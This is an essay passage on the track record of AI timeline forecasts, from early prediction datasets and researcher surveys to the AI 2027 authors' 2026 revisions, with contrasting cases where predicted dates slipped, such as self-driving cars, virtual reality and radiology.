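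Another theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and the predicted wait for AI, which is practically zero. If people had predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older forecasters would have given much shorter waits. Fear of death may still affect predictions about copying minds into computers, which would save people more directly, but nobody kept the data from the survey that suggested this.

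Many entries in the collection were duplicates or had other faults. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a corrected version with 65 predictions. In this version, people writing before 2000 expected to wait about as long for AI as people writing after 2000, which fits the joke that AI is always twenty years away. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to show much of a trend.

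The corrected data show enthusiasm in the predictions from before 1980. All six gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. The evidence of a bias toward early dates is weaker for later predictions. The median date in Armstrong and Sotala's original collection was 2030, which no longer looks especially early.

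### AI timelines since 2022

AI Impacts has also surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers saw a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in December 2024. Over those eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

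The dates are not very reliable. Only about 10% of the invited researchers answered the latest survey, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, the date was 2098 instead of 2042. Analysts also have to turn each person's answers into a curve and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgment. A change between surveys that ask the same question is more informative than any single date.

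The biggest revision moved the researchers' predicted dates 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both were impressive demonstrations, but they were also real evidence that one system could do many kinds of work. If the researchers had only been carried away by enthusiasm, their dates should have moved later again by the end of 2024, but they moved another five years earlier. All three revisions since 2016 were toward earlier dates. Forecasters who use evidence well should revise in both directions, because they would already have made any revision they could foresee. The pattern suggests that the researchers had been reacting too slowly to the evidence.

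A much more detailed forecast erred in the same direction. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when developers would be able to afford it. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that she was right about the importance of computing power but that her date now looks about twenty years too late.

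#### Shorter, then longer, in 2025

Expectations became bolder in early 2025. That April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Its scenario, a month-by-month story, had AI taking over AI research in 2027. AI progress had sped up in 2024, which was evidence for shorter timelines, but nobody knew whether the faster pace would last.

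The title of *AI 2027* made the forecast sound earlier than it was. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI more likely to come after 2030 than before. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, co-author Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034, defining AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge work.

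The mood changed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in everything. Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* reports that many users were disappointed, partly because of technical faults and because OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had effectively been proved wrong. Yet GPT-5 had set records on benchmarks, and a poor launch is weak evidence about the pace of progress, so disappointment explains at least some of the move to later predicted dates.

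Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the *AI 2027* project, had a better reason to lengthen his timeline. In December 2025 he said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and he moved his own date to around 2030. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a delay of about three years, which overstated the change because it compared the new dates with the scenario's 2027. Kokotajlo said that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 and were now "a bit longer still".

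#### Shorter again in 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates earlier again in April. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The dates moved mainly because the time horizons METR measured were growing faster than the group had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

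Another of Kokotajlo's reasons was closer to an impression. He had thought that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, so this judgment alone could account for more than a third of the change in his date. His judgment may have been right, but outsiders can't check it as they can check a doubling time.

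In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) slightly shortened their AI timelines and added two forecasting methods. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. The other uses AI companies' revenue. This lets expectations influence the forecast, because customers and investors who expect more from AI also spend more on it.

The largest revision came in November, after METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would prefer such a system to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put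 the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

The authors were responding to evidence, but they published in a hurry and warned that their model might contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but thought people should have made a large part of it months earlier, because the AI companies had already described the acceleration. He worried that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If he is right, mood partly affected when the shift happened, even though the reasons for it are sound.

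People outside the AI companies still expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 poll. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047 for AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Milestone | Date expected |
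|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI researchers | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2059 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Same | 2047 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Same | 2042 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Spring 2026 | Superforecasters | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| November 2026 | *AI 2027* authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

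Part of the gap between 2027 and 2047 exists because the dates refer to different milestones. An AI system could run a research laboratory long before AI outperforms the best lawyers, accountants and managers. But the groups also disagree about how much automated research would speed up everything else. Neither group's long-range dates have been tested yet.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts about shorter periods can be checked now, and most of them predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI researchers came closer but still underestimated it.

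Some of the largest errors were in mathematics, where AI progressed faster than forecast. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

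Time horizons show the same pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's poll, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to be between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026. Models already reached 3 hours in April.

Todd gives two reasons for his slow forecasts. He had assumed that progress might fall back to its rate before 2024, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also counted progress in percentage points. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period and keeps doubling, it reaches 16% after two more, but someone who adds two points each time expects 8%. Counting this way is close to the mistake Kurzweil calls the intuitive linear view.

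Company leaders were the main group whose predictions were too early. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. That error is small for short forecasts, but if the same ratio held for their prediction of AGI in two to five years, AGI would arrive in two to 15 years.

The most famous forecasts give a worse impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, and four of the five it had settled by September 2026 had missed. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by then. The one correct prediction was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five is a small sample, and people remember these claims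 partly because they are bold. The list and Todd's results can both be right, since the most quoted forecasts can be too early while most forecasts are too late.

Todd's evidence is limited too, because it covers only 18 months of unusually fast progress. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to stress that critics were wrong about hype. However, his misses are public and make him look like a worse forecaster. Sceptics have also made mistakes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent AGI were very wrong and gave AI companies free publicity. But in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the recent progress in mathematics, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

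### Why revenue is a weaker test

Revenue has also beaten most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion a year at that point.

But enthusiasm can raise revenue without making the models any better. A manager who fears falling behind may buy AI subscriptions for the whole staff before anyone knows whether they help. High revenue can therefore confirm a forecast partly because people believed it. Enthusiasm can't make a mathematical proof correct. It can lead people to fund the computing power used to find one, but then the capability is real and the predicted date was not too early. When forecasts of capability and revenue both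 turn out too low, the capability results are better evidence that forecasters were too cautious.

### Where dates slipped

Predicted dates for self-driving cars, by contrast, have been too early. Kurzweil's 1999 book predicted that cars would drive themselves on intelligent highways by 2009. In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but that did not happen. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Arizona in 2020, but most cars still need a driver.

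Demonstrations probably misled people. In 2013 one reader of Armstrong's article called Google's self-driving car "an unexpected leap into the future", and wrote as if it had already arrived. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles has a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without one, but would make about 12 in a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles. Reducing that to one mistake every million miles would require a car a thousand times more reliable, which would take ten years even if reliability doubled every year. A useful product can therefore arrive much later than a demonstration suggests, even when progress is exponential.

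Virtual reality missed its predicted date partly because people did not want it enough. In 2005 Kurzweil expected full immersion by 2010, with images written directly onto the retina. Headsets have been on sale for years, but most people don't use them for meetings or phone calls. His predictions that most teaching and meetings would take place remotely were still false in 2019 but came true in 2020, at least for a time. The technology had been good enough for years, but it took the pandemic to change what people were willing to do.

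In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists, who would no longer be needed. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining why that date was much too early. He says hospitals did more scans as scans became cheaper, and he had based his view of the job on a former student who did nothing but read scans. Hinton says that about a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval, so his prediction was closer for the software than for radiologists' jobs.

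Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, sees the same split across the economy. He argues that people who said AI would improve very quickly were right, but the growth and job losses many expected have not come. Todd also finds no large effect on output or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. A forecaster predicting when AI will change an industry therefore has to estimate how reliable it must be, who will pay for it and whether people will want it, as well as when a model will pass the test.

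Fair scoring also requires sceptics to give dates. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions, some dated "by" a certain year and others "no earlier than" a certain year, and he has scored them as the dates arrive. A "no earlier than" prediction fails if the technology comes sooner, so scoring it can show that a sceptic was too pessimistic, a mistake that collections of bold predictions leave out.
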